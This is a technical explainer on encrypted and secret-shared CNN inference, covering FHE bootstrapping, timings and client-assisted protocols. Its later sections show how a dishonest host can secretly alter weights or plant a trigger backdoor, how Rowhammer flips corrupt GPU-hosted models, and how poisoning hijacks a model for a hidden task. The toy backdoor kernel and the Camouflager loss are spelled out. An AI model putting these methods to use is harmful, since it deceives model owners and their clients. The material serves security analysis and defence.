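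Bootstrapping restores the levels. Suppose the modulus has shrunk to 64 and the host holds the toy ciphertext (26, 9). The host can raise the modulus to 4,096 without changing the pair, but decryption then gives 71 instead of 7, because the extra 64 no longer disappears. To remove that 64 without seeing the 71, the host has to compute the remainder after division by 64 under encryption.

A remainder is not a polynomial either, so the host approximates it with one. The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients of the ciphertext's polynomial, but CKKS multiplications act on the slots, so the host has to move the coefficients into slots before taking the remainder and back afterwards. Both moves are large matrix multiplications. *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that the first move and the step that raises the modulus are the heaviest part of the work, and that the first move alone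 took about 60% of the bootstrapping time on a typical accelerator design.

Bootstrapping itself uses 13 to 15 levels. Ebel and colleagues set their parameters so that 10 levels remain for the network afterwards. If more levels remained, the network would need fewer bootstraps, but each bootstrap and every other operation would take much longer because ciphertexts with more levels are larger.

The choice of where to bootstrap affects every later layer. Orion treats it as a shortest-path problem. It lists the levels at which each layer could run, estimates how long each option would take, including any bootstrapping needed between layers, and finds the fastest path from input to output. For ResNet-20, this takes about two seconds and gives a plan with 37 bootstraps, compared with 58 in an earlier system, Fhelipe. For ResNet-50, the plan has 351 bootstraps, compared with 8,480 in IBM's HElayers,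 although the two versions of the network differ.

### Why polynomials fail on large inputs

ReLU(x) equals x × (1 + sign(x)) / 2, where sign(x) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The host can therefore approximate ReLU using a polynomial that approximates the sign. A simple one from the literature on encrypted comparison is f(x) = (3x − x³)/2, which the host applies several times. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98, approaching the correct value of 1.

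For larger inputs it goes wrong:

| Input | After one round | After two | After three | Resulting "ReLU" | True ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −9 | 351 | −21,621,249 | −32,431,872 | 3 |

The input 2 comes out as if it were negative, and the input 3 produces a number far larger than the other values in the network, because the polynomial's x³ term is small near zero but dominates for large x. A higher-degree polynomial can fit better within its range, but it grows even faster outside it. The host can't detect the error because it sees only ciphertexts.

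The usual remedy is to shrink the inputs to each activation. Orion runs the entire training set through the unencrypted network, records how large these inputs get, and inserts a multiplication before each activation to scale them to between −1 and 1. This should work for images similar to the training data, but an unusual image could push a value out of range, and the client would receive nonsense.

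Shrinking also moves many values close to zero, where the sign is hardest to find. Four rounds of f raise 0.01 only to about 0.05, so the ReLU result is 0.0053 instead of 0.01. Ebel and colleagues therefore use three polynomials in a row, of degrees 15, 15 and 27. Each ReLU then takes 14 levels, which is more than one bootstrap provides.

They also tried SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, which a single polynomial of degree 127 can approximate in 7 levels. Encrypted prediction became 1.77 times faster on average, and on ResNet-20 the time fell from 618 to 301 seconds. However, the networks lost about 2.1 percentage points of accuracy even without encryption. *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts* (2023) used GELU, another smooth activation, and found that a small input range reduced the noise from both bootstrapping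 and approximation.

Designers can also train the network with a polynomial activation, so the host has nothing to approximate. In *HyPHEN* (2023), three ResNets trained this way lost at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under encryption, whereas an earlier system that approximated ReLU lost 0.09 to 0.21 points. For small networks, squaring is enough. Using squaring as the activation, Orion ran LeNet, an early CNN, on encrypted MNIST digits in 2.9 seconds each without bootstrapping. It classified 99.31% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, the same as without encryption.

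### Current speed

ResNet-20 on a single CIFAR-10 photograph gives the best comparison between systems, although they differ in the details of the network and the encryption:

| System | Hardware | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Ebel and colleagues, with ReLU | One CPU thread | 618 seconds |
| Ebel and colleagues, with SiLU | One CPU thread | 301 seconds |
| *NPUFHE* (2026) | Ascend NPU, an AI processor | 9.87 seconds |
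| *Theodosian* (2025) | Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU | 0.467 seconds |
| Kim and colleagues, with SiLU | Custom chip, simulated | 0.033 seconds |
| No encryption | One CPU thread | 0.002 seconds |

Encryption has little effect on this network's accuracy. *NPUFHE* reports 92.21% with encryption and 92.41% without. Ebel and colleagues measured 93.4% on a random sample of 1,000 encrypted images, compared with 93.2% without encryption. That small gain is probably due to chance in the sampling.

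Large batches are not always faster for the client. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) processes up to 512 photographs together and averages 8.86 seconds per image, with 92.2% accuracy against 92.8% on unencrypted images. However, each client has to wait about 76 minutes for the full batch to finish.

GPU times are now close to a limit set by data movement. According to *Theodosian*, the processing cores have to read and write 53 GB of data for one bootstrap. On an RTX 5090 this would take at least 8.8 milliseconds even if all the data came from the GPU's fast on-chip cache. The measured time is 15.2 milliseconds, so better programming alone could make bootstrapping at most 1.73 times faster. Some recent changes to the algorithm reduce the data to 44 GB. *Cerium* (2025) spreads the work over several GPUs instead and came within a factor of 4.4 of the best dedicated chip designs, though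 its results for large models are for language models rather than CNNs.

Kim and colleagues have only simulated their chip. They estimate that it would occupy 190 square millimetres and claim that it would run encrypted CNNs 4.7 to 32 times slower than unencrypted ones. That comparison sets a whole custom chip against a single CPU thread, which makes the slowdown look smaller than it is. Intel has manufactured an FHE chip of similar size, called HERACLES.

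ImageNet photographs are much harder because they have 49 times as many numbers as CIFAR-10 photographs and the networks are larger. Ebel and colleagues needed 8.98 hours to run ResNet-50 on one encrypted photograph with a single CPU thread. Because this took so long, they did only one encrypted run, and the 76.2% accuracy they report is for the unencrypted network. The encrypted output matched the unencrypted one to about 8 bits of precision.

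GPUs help here too. *NeuJeans* (2023) ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 on single ImageNet photographs with one Nvidia A100. Ran and colleagues reorganised the packing so that nearly every slot holds useful data throughout the network. They report 240 seconds per image for ResNet-18 in batches of 16, or about 64 minutes per batch. They list bootstrapping as an additional 191 seconds, but it is unclear whether the 240 seconds include it.

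For comparison, the three-server system PIGEON from the previous section processed about eight ImageNet photographs per second with ResNet-50, a larger network, while also hiding the model. Its servers had to exchange a great deal of data, and its security depends on them not colluding. FHE avoids both requirements, but it currently takes roughly two thousand times as long per photograph.

Companies already use homomorphic encryption for smaller image tasks. Kim and colleagues cite Apple's private visual search, which identifies landmarks in a user's photos. The phone runs the neural network and sends only an encrypted list of numbers describing the picture, which Apple's server compares with a database. This comparison takes far less computation than an encrypted CNN because it is mostly linear.

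### Sharing the work with the client

If the client helps during the computation, the host can avoid both bootstrapping and polynomial activations. Xie and colleagues describe an early version, which Orlandi and others proposed in 2007. The host computes the linear part of a layer on ciphertexts and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts it, applies the activation, encrypts the output again, which resets the noise, and sends it back. Because the client can learn about the model from the intermediate values, Orlandi's team added safeguards such as shuffling their order.

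Later protocols hide the intermediate values with random masks. Suppose the host has computed an encrypted 21. It subtracts a random number, 45, under encryption and sends the result to the client, which decrypts it to −24, or 40 after wrapping round. The client's 40 and the host's 45 are secret shares of 21. Client and host then compute ReLU on the shares with a garbled circuit or oblivious transfer, as the two servers do in the previous section, and each gets a new share of the output. The client encrypts its share and sends it to the host, which adds its own share and starts on the next layer.

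Several systems have improved on this pattern:

- MiniONN (2017) uses homomorphic encryption only before the image arrives, to prepare multiplication triplets, and garbled circuits for ReLU.
- Gazelle (2018) computes the linear layers directly on packed ciphertexts, with rotations much like those in the toy example.
- Delphi (2020) moves the expensive encryption into a preparation phase.
- CrypTFlow2 (2020) replaces garbled circuits with comparisons based on oblivious transfer, which need much less data.
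- Cheetah (2022) gets rid of the rotations.

Suppose Delphi has to multiply the pixel 7 by the weight 3. Before the client has an image, it picks a random mask, 5, and sends it encrypted to the host. The host multiplies it by 3, subtracts its own random number, 20, and returns the encrypted result, which the client decrypts as −5, or 59 modulo 64. When the image arrives, the client sends 7 − 5 = 2 unencrypted, and the host computes 3×2 + 20 = 26 in ordinary arithmetic. The client's share, 59, and the host's share, 26, add up to 85, which is 21 modulo 64, the product of 7 and 3. The host has learned only the masked value 2, and once the image arrives the linear layer takes hardly more computation than it would without privacy.

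Cheetah uses polynomial multiplication to compute sums of products. To compute 2×4 + 3×5, it encodes the pixels 2 and 3 as the polynomial 2 + 3X and the weights 4 and 5, in reverse order, as 5 + 4X. Their product is 10 + 23X + 12X², and the middle coefficient, 23, is the required sum. Because the numbers are in coefficients rather than slots, the host doesn't need to perform rotations.

The two approaches compare like this:

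| | FHE alone | Client and host together |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | One upload and one download | At least one exchange for every ReLU layer |
| Client's work | Encrypts the image, decrypts the scores | Takes part in every ReLU layer |
| ReLU | Polynomial approximation | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Bootstrapping | Yes, for deep networks | No |
| Data sent per image | Depends on the size of the image and the scores | Also grows with the number of ReLU values |

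With FHE, the client also has to send its evaluation keys, but only once. An interactive protocol exchanges messages at every ReLU layer, and the delays add up over long distances. ResNet-20 has 19 ReLU layers, and Mohassel and Zhang measured a delay of 72 milliseconds between the two coasts of the United States. At that delay, the messages would take at least 1.4 seconds with one round trip per layer, and a layer usually needs several. That is still much less than the minutes FHE takes on a CPU, but not obviously better than the half second it takes on a GPU.

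*RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives two advantages of FHE. Clients don't have to stay online, which suits those with weak machines or slow connections, and FHE is more secure against attacks that exploit the exchange between layers, such as a client breaking the protocol to extract the model. But a client can still probe the model through its answers. The paper's attack changes an image step by step, guided by the decrypted scores, until the network misclassifies it. It needed three to eight times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

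### Encrypting the model as well

The model's owner may also want to hide the weights from a third-party host. None of the timings above cover this case. In *NPUFHE*, for example, the client encrypts only the image, and the weights stay in plaintext. With encrypted weights, every multiplication in a convolution involves two ciphertexts, which takes much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number.

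The host can easily combine an image and a model only if both are encrypted under the same key, and the client needs that key to read its result. CryptoDL and E2DM therefore encrypt the weights under the client's key, so a client that obtains the encrypted weights can read the model. A dishonest host could pass the encrypted weights to a client or pose as a client itself.

Multi-key encryption lets the host combine ciphertexts under different keys. The toy scheme can do this as well. The client has encrypted the pixel 7 under its key, 5, as (26, 9). The owner encrypts the weight 3 under its own key, 11, as (23, 4), since 23 + 4×11 = 67 wraps round to 3. The host multiplies each half of one ciphertext by each half of the other:

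| Product | Modulo 64 | Multiply by, to decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 26×23 | 22 | 1 |
| 9×23 | 15 | The client's key, 5 |
| 26×4 | 40 | The owner's key, 11 |
| 9×4 | 36 | Both keys, 5×11 = 55 |

The total is 22 + 75 + 440 + 1,980 = 2,517, which wraps round to 21. Neither key is enough on its own, so the client can't decrypt the model and the owner can't decrypt the image. In real schemes, the host uses evaluation keys from both parties to fold the last product into the other three, so the ciphertext doesn't grow with every multiplication. The result still has three parts instead of two, and each further key adds another.

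To decrypt a result, the owner multiplies its part by its key, adds noise to hide the key, and sends this partial decryption to the client, which finishes the decryption. The owner, or someone it trusts with its key, therefore has to be available for every prediction, whereas in Li and colleagues' scheme the owner can go offline after handing out the shares. The owner also has to be careful about which ciphertexts it helps decrypt, because a dishonest host could send it something other than a finished result.

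## What can the host change in the model, and does encryption prevent it?

Encrypting or secret-sharing the weights stops a third-party host from reading them, but the host still does all the arithmetic and can depart from the computation the owner and client agreed on. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list ways an AI provider could cheat. It could serve a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for, or skip the model and return stored answers to similar questions. It could also alter particular answers or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a trigger. They focus mostly on language models, but all of this applies to CNNs too.

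Of these changes, the host is probably most tempted to serve a smaller model. Ebel and colleagues needed almost nine hours of CPU time to run ResNet-50 on one encrypted photograph. A host that sells ResNet-50 predictions but runs a much smaller network would avoid most of that computation, and the client would receive ciphertexts that look the same.

What a dishonest host can do depends on whether it can read the weights and, if not, on how the owner has hidden them:

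| Change | Host owns the model | Host runs another party's model in clear | Owner encrypts the model with HE | Owner shares the model between two servers, and one cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve a different model | Yes, any model | Yes, including a compressed copy of the owner's | Yes, but only a model it has from elsewhere | Only roughly, and without saving any work |
| Edit the weights | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly | Can replace a weight, or shift it by a known amount without knowing its value | Can shift a weight by a known amount without knowing its value |
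| Add a backdoor | Yes, and can test it | Yes, and can test it | Yes, alongside the hidden model, but cannot test it | Difficult |
| Evaluate another function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if it prepares the ReLU circuits |
| Alter the output | Yes | Yes | Can replace or shift any score | Can shift any score |

In the first two arrangements, the client may encrypt its image. The host then can't pick out patients by what their scans show, but it usually knows which customer sent an image, so it could serve some customers a worse model. In the last arrangement, two servers that collude can pool their shares and read the weights, so they can do everything a host can do with an unencrypted model.

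### Changing a weight without seeing it

In the two-server example, the owner splits the weight 3 into the shares 10 and 57, and the servers multiply it by the pixel 7. Suppose server 1 uses 11 instead of 10 and otherwise follows the protocol.

| | Honest run | Server 1 uses 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1's share of the weight | 10 | 11 |
| Server 2's share of the weight | 57 | 57 |
| Weight | 3 | 4 |
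| Server 1's share of V, the masked weight | 41 | 42 |
| V | 1 | 2 |
| Server 1's share of the result | 34 | 20 |
| Server 2's share of the result | 51 | 8 |
| Result | 21 | 28 |

If the servers return this result, the client adds 20 and 8 and gets 28, which is 7×4 instead of 7×3. Masked values look random, so Server 2 cannot tell that the 42 it received should have been 41. Server 1 knows that the weight went up by 1, but not whether it went from 3 to 4 or from 40 to 41, so the privacy guarantee still holds even though the answer is wrong.

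Server 1 can cheat for the same reason that the sharing hides the weight. Server 2's share, 57, is compatible with every number from 0 to 63 as the other share, and each of those numbers gives a different weight. If some of them were impossible, server 2 could rule out some values of the weight from its own share. Since all are possible, any number that server 1 puts in will pass as a genuine share.

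More servers can help, because some sharing schemes store the secret with enough redundancy for the servers to check that they have reconstructed it correctly. But a server can also cheat during a multiplication, when it produces new shares, leaving the servers with consistent shares of a wrong number. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) focuses on schemes with this redundancy and an honest majority of servers, a setup it describes as common in practice. Its attacks are on training rather than prediction, but they also work against the simple additive sharing used here.

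Server 1 can also leave the weights alone and change the final scores. The toy network in the first section gives "fracture" a score of 5 and "no fracture" a score of 1. Suppose the servers hold the "no fracture" score as 20 and 45. If server 1 sends the client 26 instead of 20, the client adds 26 and 45, gets 71, and wraps it round to 7, so "no fracture" wins by 7 to 5.

To do this, server 1 has to know which score belongs to which answer, and it has to guess how much to add because it can't see the scores. Adding too much can make the total wrap round to a negative number, though 64-bit shares have a large enough range to leave a wide margin. Adding a small amount might do more harm in the long run. If server 1 had added only 2, the answer for this image would have stayed the same, and only images where "fracture" led by less than 2 would have changed. The model would then slightly favour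 "no fracture" in the hardest cases, and the client would find it difficult to tell apart from an ordinary model that is a bit worse than advertised.

The server that garbles the ReLU circuit can also change the model by garbling a different circuit, because the evaluator works on encrypted gates and can't see what an AND gate really computes. For example, the garbler could invert the result of the comparison, so that the circuit keeps negative numbers and drops positive ones.

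Protocols with malicious security add checks that catch a server using the wrong share. According to *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025), those that tolerate a dishonest majority guarantee only that the honest parties can abort. A cheater can still learn the output and then stop the protocol before the others receive it. The paper proposes adding a helper, a third party that holds no data and follows the protocol.

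### Changing a ciphertext without the key

Homomorphic encryption has the same weakness. In the toy scheme, the client's key is 5 and the pixel 7 is encrypted as (26, 9). The host should multiply both halves by 3. If it multiplies them by 4 instead, it gets (104, 36), which is (40, 36) modulo 64. The client then computes 40 + 36×5 = 220, which is 28 modulo 64, or 7×4. The host can also add 6 to the first half of the original ciphertext to get (32, 9), which decrypts to 13, or 7 + 6. It can create a valid ciphertext without the client's, since (5, 0) decrypts to 5 under every key.

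A client might notice a zero in the second half of the ciphertext. But real schemes usually come with a public key, which lets anyone encrypt a number that only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. The host can use this key to make normal-looking ciphertexts of any scores, or to add a chosen number to a genuine score.

A ciphertext is malleable if someone without the key can change its contents in a predictable way. Ordinary encrypted messages usually carry a tag, computed with a secret key, that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Such a tag wouldn't work here, because the requested computation would break it too. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) point out in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that computing on encrypted data requires malleable ciphertexts, so the host can always depart from the computation the client requested. They write that virtually all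 fully homomorphic encryption schemes and applications assume the host won't.

*Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a messaging service. Alice encrypts her address book and sends it to the service, which is supposed to compute which of her contacts are users. A dishonest server can skip the computation and send the encrypted address book back. Alice decrypts it and concludes that all her contacts use the service.

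Encrypting the model as well doesn't stop the host from changing it. In the multi-key example, the owner encrypts the weight 3 under its key, 11, as (23, 4). The host can change this to (24, 4), which decrypts to 24 + 4×11 = 68, which reduces to 4. It can also replace the ciphertext with (4, 0), or with a fresh encryption of any other number. By replacing every weight, it can run a different network. It can't run a compressed version of the owner's network, because compression requires reading the weights, but it could download a free model and run that instead. Whoever helps to decrypt the result sees an ordinary ciphertext either way.

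### Backdoors and blind edits

A host that can read the weights can change them much more carefully. Jin and colleagues treat planting a backdoor as an optimisation problem, where θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for the changes to them:

```
find the smallest Δ such that the model with weights θ + Δ
  - gives the attacker's answer on every input with the trigger
  - still answers ordinary inputs correctly
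```

The attacker may instead want the model to get particular inputs wrong, such as one patient's scan. The standard method for both goals is gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the answers, adjusts all the weights a little in the right direction, and repeats. This calculation requires the values of the weights. The changes can be limited to part of the model. Jin and colleagues edited only four layers when they tested two published backdoor methods on a language model with eight billion weights.

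A host that can't read the weights can still add random numbers to many of them, which will make the model worse, or shift a score to favour one answer. It can't work out which small change would produce a particular behaviour, and it can't check the result of a change because it can't decrypt the answers.

However, a host that works on ciphertexts doesn't have to hide its backdoor in the existing weights. It can add new ones. Suppose the pixels in the toy network are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and the host adds a third kernel with the weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. It subtracts 7 from this kernel's output before the ReLU (CNNs often add or subtract a constant like this). On the original image, the kernel gives 1, 4, 4 and −5. All of these are below 7, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the scores stay at 5 and 1. In fact, the only 2×2 patch that gives more than 7 is this one:

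```
4 0
0 4
```

It gives 8, which leaves 1 after the subtraction. Suppose someone puts this patch in the bottom-right corner of the image. The original network would score this image 7.25 for "fracture" and −2.75 for "no fracture". The extra kernel's output is 1 at one position and 0 at the other three, so average pooling turns it into 0.25. If the host gives this value a weight of 60 for "no fracture", it adds 15 to that score, raising it to 12.25, which is above the 7.25 for "fracture". Every image without the patch gets the same scores as before.

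The host didn't need to know any of the original weights to do this, only to guess that 60 would be large enough. If the owner has encrypted the model, the host can still run the extra kernel on the encrypted image with its own known weights and add the result to the encrypted score. The ReLU would take some extra computation, and its polynomial approximation would probably change the scores of ordinary images slightly. Hiding the weights therefore prevents finely tuned edits but not backdoors.

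A single dishonest server in a two-server scheme would find this harder, because the other server computes only the agreed layers and won't help to run an extra kernel. It could instead take over an existing kernel by adding numbers so large that the original weights hardly matter. If it added 100 times the trigger kernel, the old weights would contribute only about 1% of the total. ReLU and average pooling work the same way on large numbers as on small ones, so the kernel would detect the trigger but no longer do its original job. Losing one kernel may not matter much in a layer with 64. But the server would also have to carry the signal through all the later layers without being able to test anything.

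The server could try to replace the whole model this way, but the numbers would grow by a factor of about 100 in every layer. By the fifth layer they would exceed 2³², the limit above which Mohassel and Zhang's rounding rule becomes unreliable. The server would also save no computation, since both servers would still have to do all the original work.

### When the host owns the model

Manipulation is hard to define when the host trained the model itself. The weights are then the host's own input to the protocol, so if the host retrains the model and switches to the new weights, the protocol still computes the correct output for those weights.

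Viand and colleagues note that earlier research on integrity for FHE mostly assumed that the client supplies both the encrypted data and the function to compute, so the client knows what a correct answer means. But in practice, the server often chooses the function and adds private inputs, as an AI service does with its model. Unless the function has been specified, the client can't check whether the server computed the right one.

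When a host owns its model, changing it counts as manipulation only if the change breaks a promise the host made. For example, Li and colleagues' switch to average pooling left their network with 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A host that had promised at least 70% accuracy could make this change without breaking its word, but a host that had promised to run one particular network could not, even if the new network were more accurate. A host that had promised only "our latest model" could change almost anything.

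A host can commit to a specific model without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the weights that is practically certain to change if even one weight does. Jin and colleagues assume that the provider publishes a hash of its base model before it agrees any contracts, so that it can't prepare a doctored version for a particular customer. The client still needs other evidence that the promised model processed its image.

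If the host runs somebody else's model, it is usually clear what counts as a change, because the owner has the original file. When a hospital trust uses a vendor's product on a shared NHS cloud, both the trust and the vendor would expect the host to run the vendor's weights unchanged.

### Corruption by other users of the same hardware

The weights can also change even if the host is honest. Cloud providers sometimes let several customers take turns on one GPU, with their data side by side in its memory. The memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

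Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with a type of memory called GDDR6. They found only eight, but used them to corrupt five well-known CNNs belonging to another user of the same GPU. They measured accuracy on ImageNet before and after flipping a single bit:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
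|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The corrupted networks did no better than random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes because of how computers store fractions. Each of these weights used 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the size of the number. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277, which outweighs everything else in the layer. Flips in the bits that hold the number's digits lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

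These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, with a different weight hit each time. On average, the networks lost over 99% of their accuracy within eight attempts. However, none of the flips landed on the critical bit of models with 32-bit weights, and two other NVIDIA GPUs showed no flips at all. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two.

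NVIDIA responded by advising customers to turn ECC on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning applications by 3% to 10% and reduced available memory by about 6.5%. *GPUBreach* (2026), a follow-up attack, suggests that people who don't share their GPU or don't run machine learning may leave ECC off because of these drawbacks.

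In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that the advice was insufficient. Their attack, tested on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, caused up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the first attack. With ECC off, they found 387 places where two bits flipped close together and two places where three did. ECC can't repair two such flips, and it may change three into a wrong value without reporting an error. On an A6000 with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. They couldn't run this test on the other three models because they had rented them from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

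The bit flips also let an ordinary user gain full control of the computer, even with memory error correction (ECC) on. An outsider with that control can read and edit every model on the machine, as a dishonest host could.

The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and the company published a security notice in August. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates a shared computing pool for researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with isolation that limits which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach, monitoring for memory errors, and a review of how customers share GPUs. NVIDIA says this isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host computer. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the researchers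 believe a complete fix needs new hardware. Neither they nor NVIDIA saw any bit flips on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in many data-centre GPUs.

Secret sharing wouldn't protect the weights from such faults either. In the modulo-64 example, server 1 stores 10, its share of the weight, as 001010. If the first bit flips, the share becomes 42 and the weight becomes 42 + 57 = 99, which wraps around to 35 and represents −29 instead of 3. The client would get a wrong answer even though both servers were honest, and couldn't tell whether a fault or a cheating server had caused it.

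## What is model hijacking, and could a cloud host do it?

Most of the changes in the previous section make the model give clients wrong answers. An attacker can also make the model do a second task without changing the answers clients get. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) called this attack model hijacking. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022, they showed how to do it by poisoning a classifier's training data, which means secretly adding chosen images to it.

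Suppose an owner trains a network on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes from airplane to truck, and an attacker wants to use it to read handwritten digits. The attacker pairs the digits with the classes in order, so 0 goes with airplane, 1 with automobile, 2 with bird, 3 with cat, and so on up to 9 with truck. Any pairing would work as long as it stays the same. The attacker then adds pictures of digits to the owner's training data under the paired labels, so every 3 is labeled "cat". Once the owner has trained and released the model, the attacker sends it a picture of a 3, gets back "cat", and looks up the matching digit. People who send photographs still get the right answers.

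Salem and colleagues name two harms. The first is to accountability, since the owner may get the blame for an illegal or unethical service that the model provides without the owner's knowledge. Their examples are recognising faces in pornographic films and guessing people's sexuality from their faces. The second is parasitic computing, where the attacker runs its application on a model that somebody else pays to host. At the time, Google charged between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour to host a model in Europe.

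They set four requirements for a successful hijack:

1. The model does its original job about as well as before, or better.
2. The attacker disguises its images to look like the owner's.
3. The model gets the second task right on disguised images.
4. On the same images without the disguise, the model does far worse, ideally no better than chance.

The last requirement keeps anyone from discovering the second task by accident. A curious user who sends a plain 3 gets a meaningless answer.

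### Disguising the images

Digits would stand out among colour photographs, so the attacker trains a second network, the Camouflager, to disguise them. It takes in a digit and a photograph that resembles the owner's data, say of a frog. Two encoders turn the two images into lists of numbers, and a decoder turns both lists into a single new image. Training adjusts the Camouflager's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

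```
| new image - photograph |  +  | F(new image) - F(digit) |
```

The first term is the visual loss, which adds up the differences between the pixels of the new image and those of the frog. The second is the semantic loss, which compares features instead of pixels. F stands for MobileNetV2, a ready-made image network, and the features are the numbers in its second-to-last layer. When the sum is small, the new image looks like a frog to a person but resembles a 3 to the network. This is possible because CNNs react to pixel patterns that people hardly notice, which also explains why adversarial examples work.

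The attacker disguises its training images this way, and later disguises every query before sending it. The Camouflager uses no information about the target model, so the attacker can reuse it against other models. Salem and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 and reused it to hijack a model for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The hijacked model classified the disguised digits with 99.5% accuracy.

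If both tasks use colour photographs, the new image tends to keep too many of the frog's features. For this case, a version called Adverse Chameleon subtracts a third term, | F(new image) − F(photograph) |, which rewards the Camouflager for moving the new image's features away from the frog's. The simpler version without this term is called Chameleon.

### How well it worked

Salem and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a standard CNN. Besides images of digits and CIFAR-10, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, which they sorted into eight classes by whether the person had heavy makeup, a smile and a slightly open mouth.

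| Hidden task | Original task | Original accuracy, clean model | Original accuracy, hijacked model | Hidden task, disguised images | Hidden task, undisguised poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| MNIST digits | CelebA | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CelebA faces | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 80.4% | 84.2% | 56.8% | 86.8% |

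The first row is the clearest success. The CIFAR-10 model lost half a percentage point on its original task and classified disguised digits almost perfectly, while its accuracy on plain digits was about 10%, which is chance. The attack worked less well with faces. The model lost 3.8 points on its original task and classified 73.7% of the faces correctly, though a network trained only on CelebA reaches at most 80.4%. The paper is inconsistent about the last two rows. One paragraph swaps the two directions, and the introduction gives 58.6% instead of 56.8%, but the conclusion and the later experiments agree with the table.

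The two rows with CelebA as the original task have a bigger problem, because a model with eight possible answers can't tell ten digits apart and should reach at most about 80% on them. Salem and colleagues mention sampling eight classes at one step and may have left out two digits, but they don't explain the 99.5%.

The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. The main experiments added 40,000 disguised images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 44% of the total. For digits, 10,000 images (17%) worked just as well. For faces, using only 20,000 lowered accuracy on the hidden task to 63.2%. An owner who collects data from many small contributors would probably not take that much data from one source.

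### Poisoning, backdoors and hijacking

Ordinary data poisoning is meant to make a model worse at its job. A backdoor ties a trigger to an answer the attacker chose, like the patch in the previous section that turned "fracture" into "no fracture". A hijacked model performs a different task for the attacker. For example, the attacker might send it an image of a face, get back "fracture", and read that label as the name of a particular person.

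Salem and colleagues consider a backdoor a special case of hijacking, in which the second task is to give every image with the trigger the same label. Usually, though, a backdoor hurts clients who rely on the answer, whereas hijacking mainly hurts the model's owner and may never affect the owner's clients. A client who checks only whether its own answers are right is therefore unlikely to notice hijacking.

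### Attackers who train the model

In the original attack, the second task can't have more classes than the first. Salem and colleagues tried to get round this by querying the model twice per image, but accuracy on the second task fell below 30%. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CAMH*, removed the limit by using the model's scores instead of its final label.

The fracture model in the first section shows how this works. It has two scores, and the attacker wants to distinguish three people, A, B and C. The attacker adds a small layer after the scores that computes a new score for each person:

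```
A = fracture - no fracture
B = no fracture - fracture
C = 2
```

If the model gives 5 for "fracture" and 1 for "no fracture", the new scores are 4, −4 and 2, so the answer is A. If it gives 5 and 4, the new scores are 1, −1 and 2, so the answer is C. The model's label is "fracture" both times, but its scores are enough to tell A and C apart.

In CAMH, the attacker trains the model and the extra layer together, then keeps the layer and hands over only the model. During training, the attacker alternates between the two tasks and learns one fixed noise pattern, which it adds to every image of the hidden task. The attacker controls the whole training process, either because the owner hired it to train the model or because it offers the finished model for free on a site such as Hugging Face. Nobody else sees the training images, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise them.

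He and colleagues report that hijacked models kept around 98% or more of a clean model's accuracy on the original task. On the hidden task, most reached over 85% of the accuracy of a network trained for that task alone. This fell, but stayed above 60%, when they hid a set of 43 traffic signs in a model for ten digits. Most of the attack's effectiveness seems to come from controlling the training. When they hid house numbers in a digit model, plain training on both tasks reached 92.2% of a dedicated network's accuracy, and adding the noise and the extra layer raised this to 94.7%.

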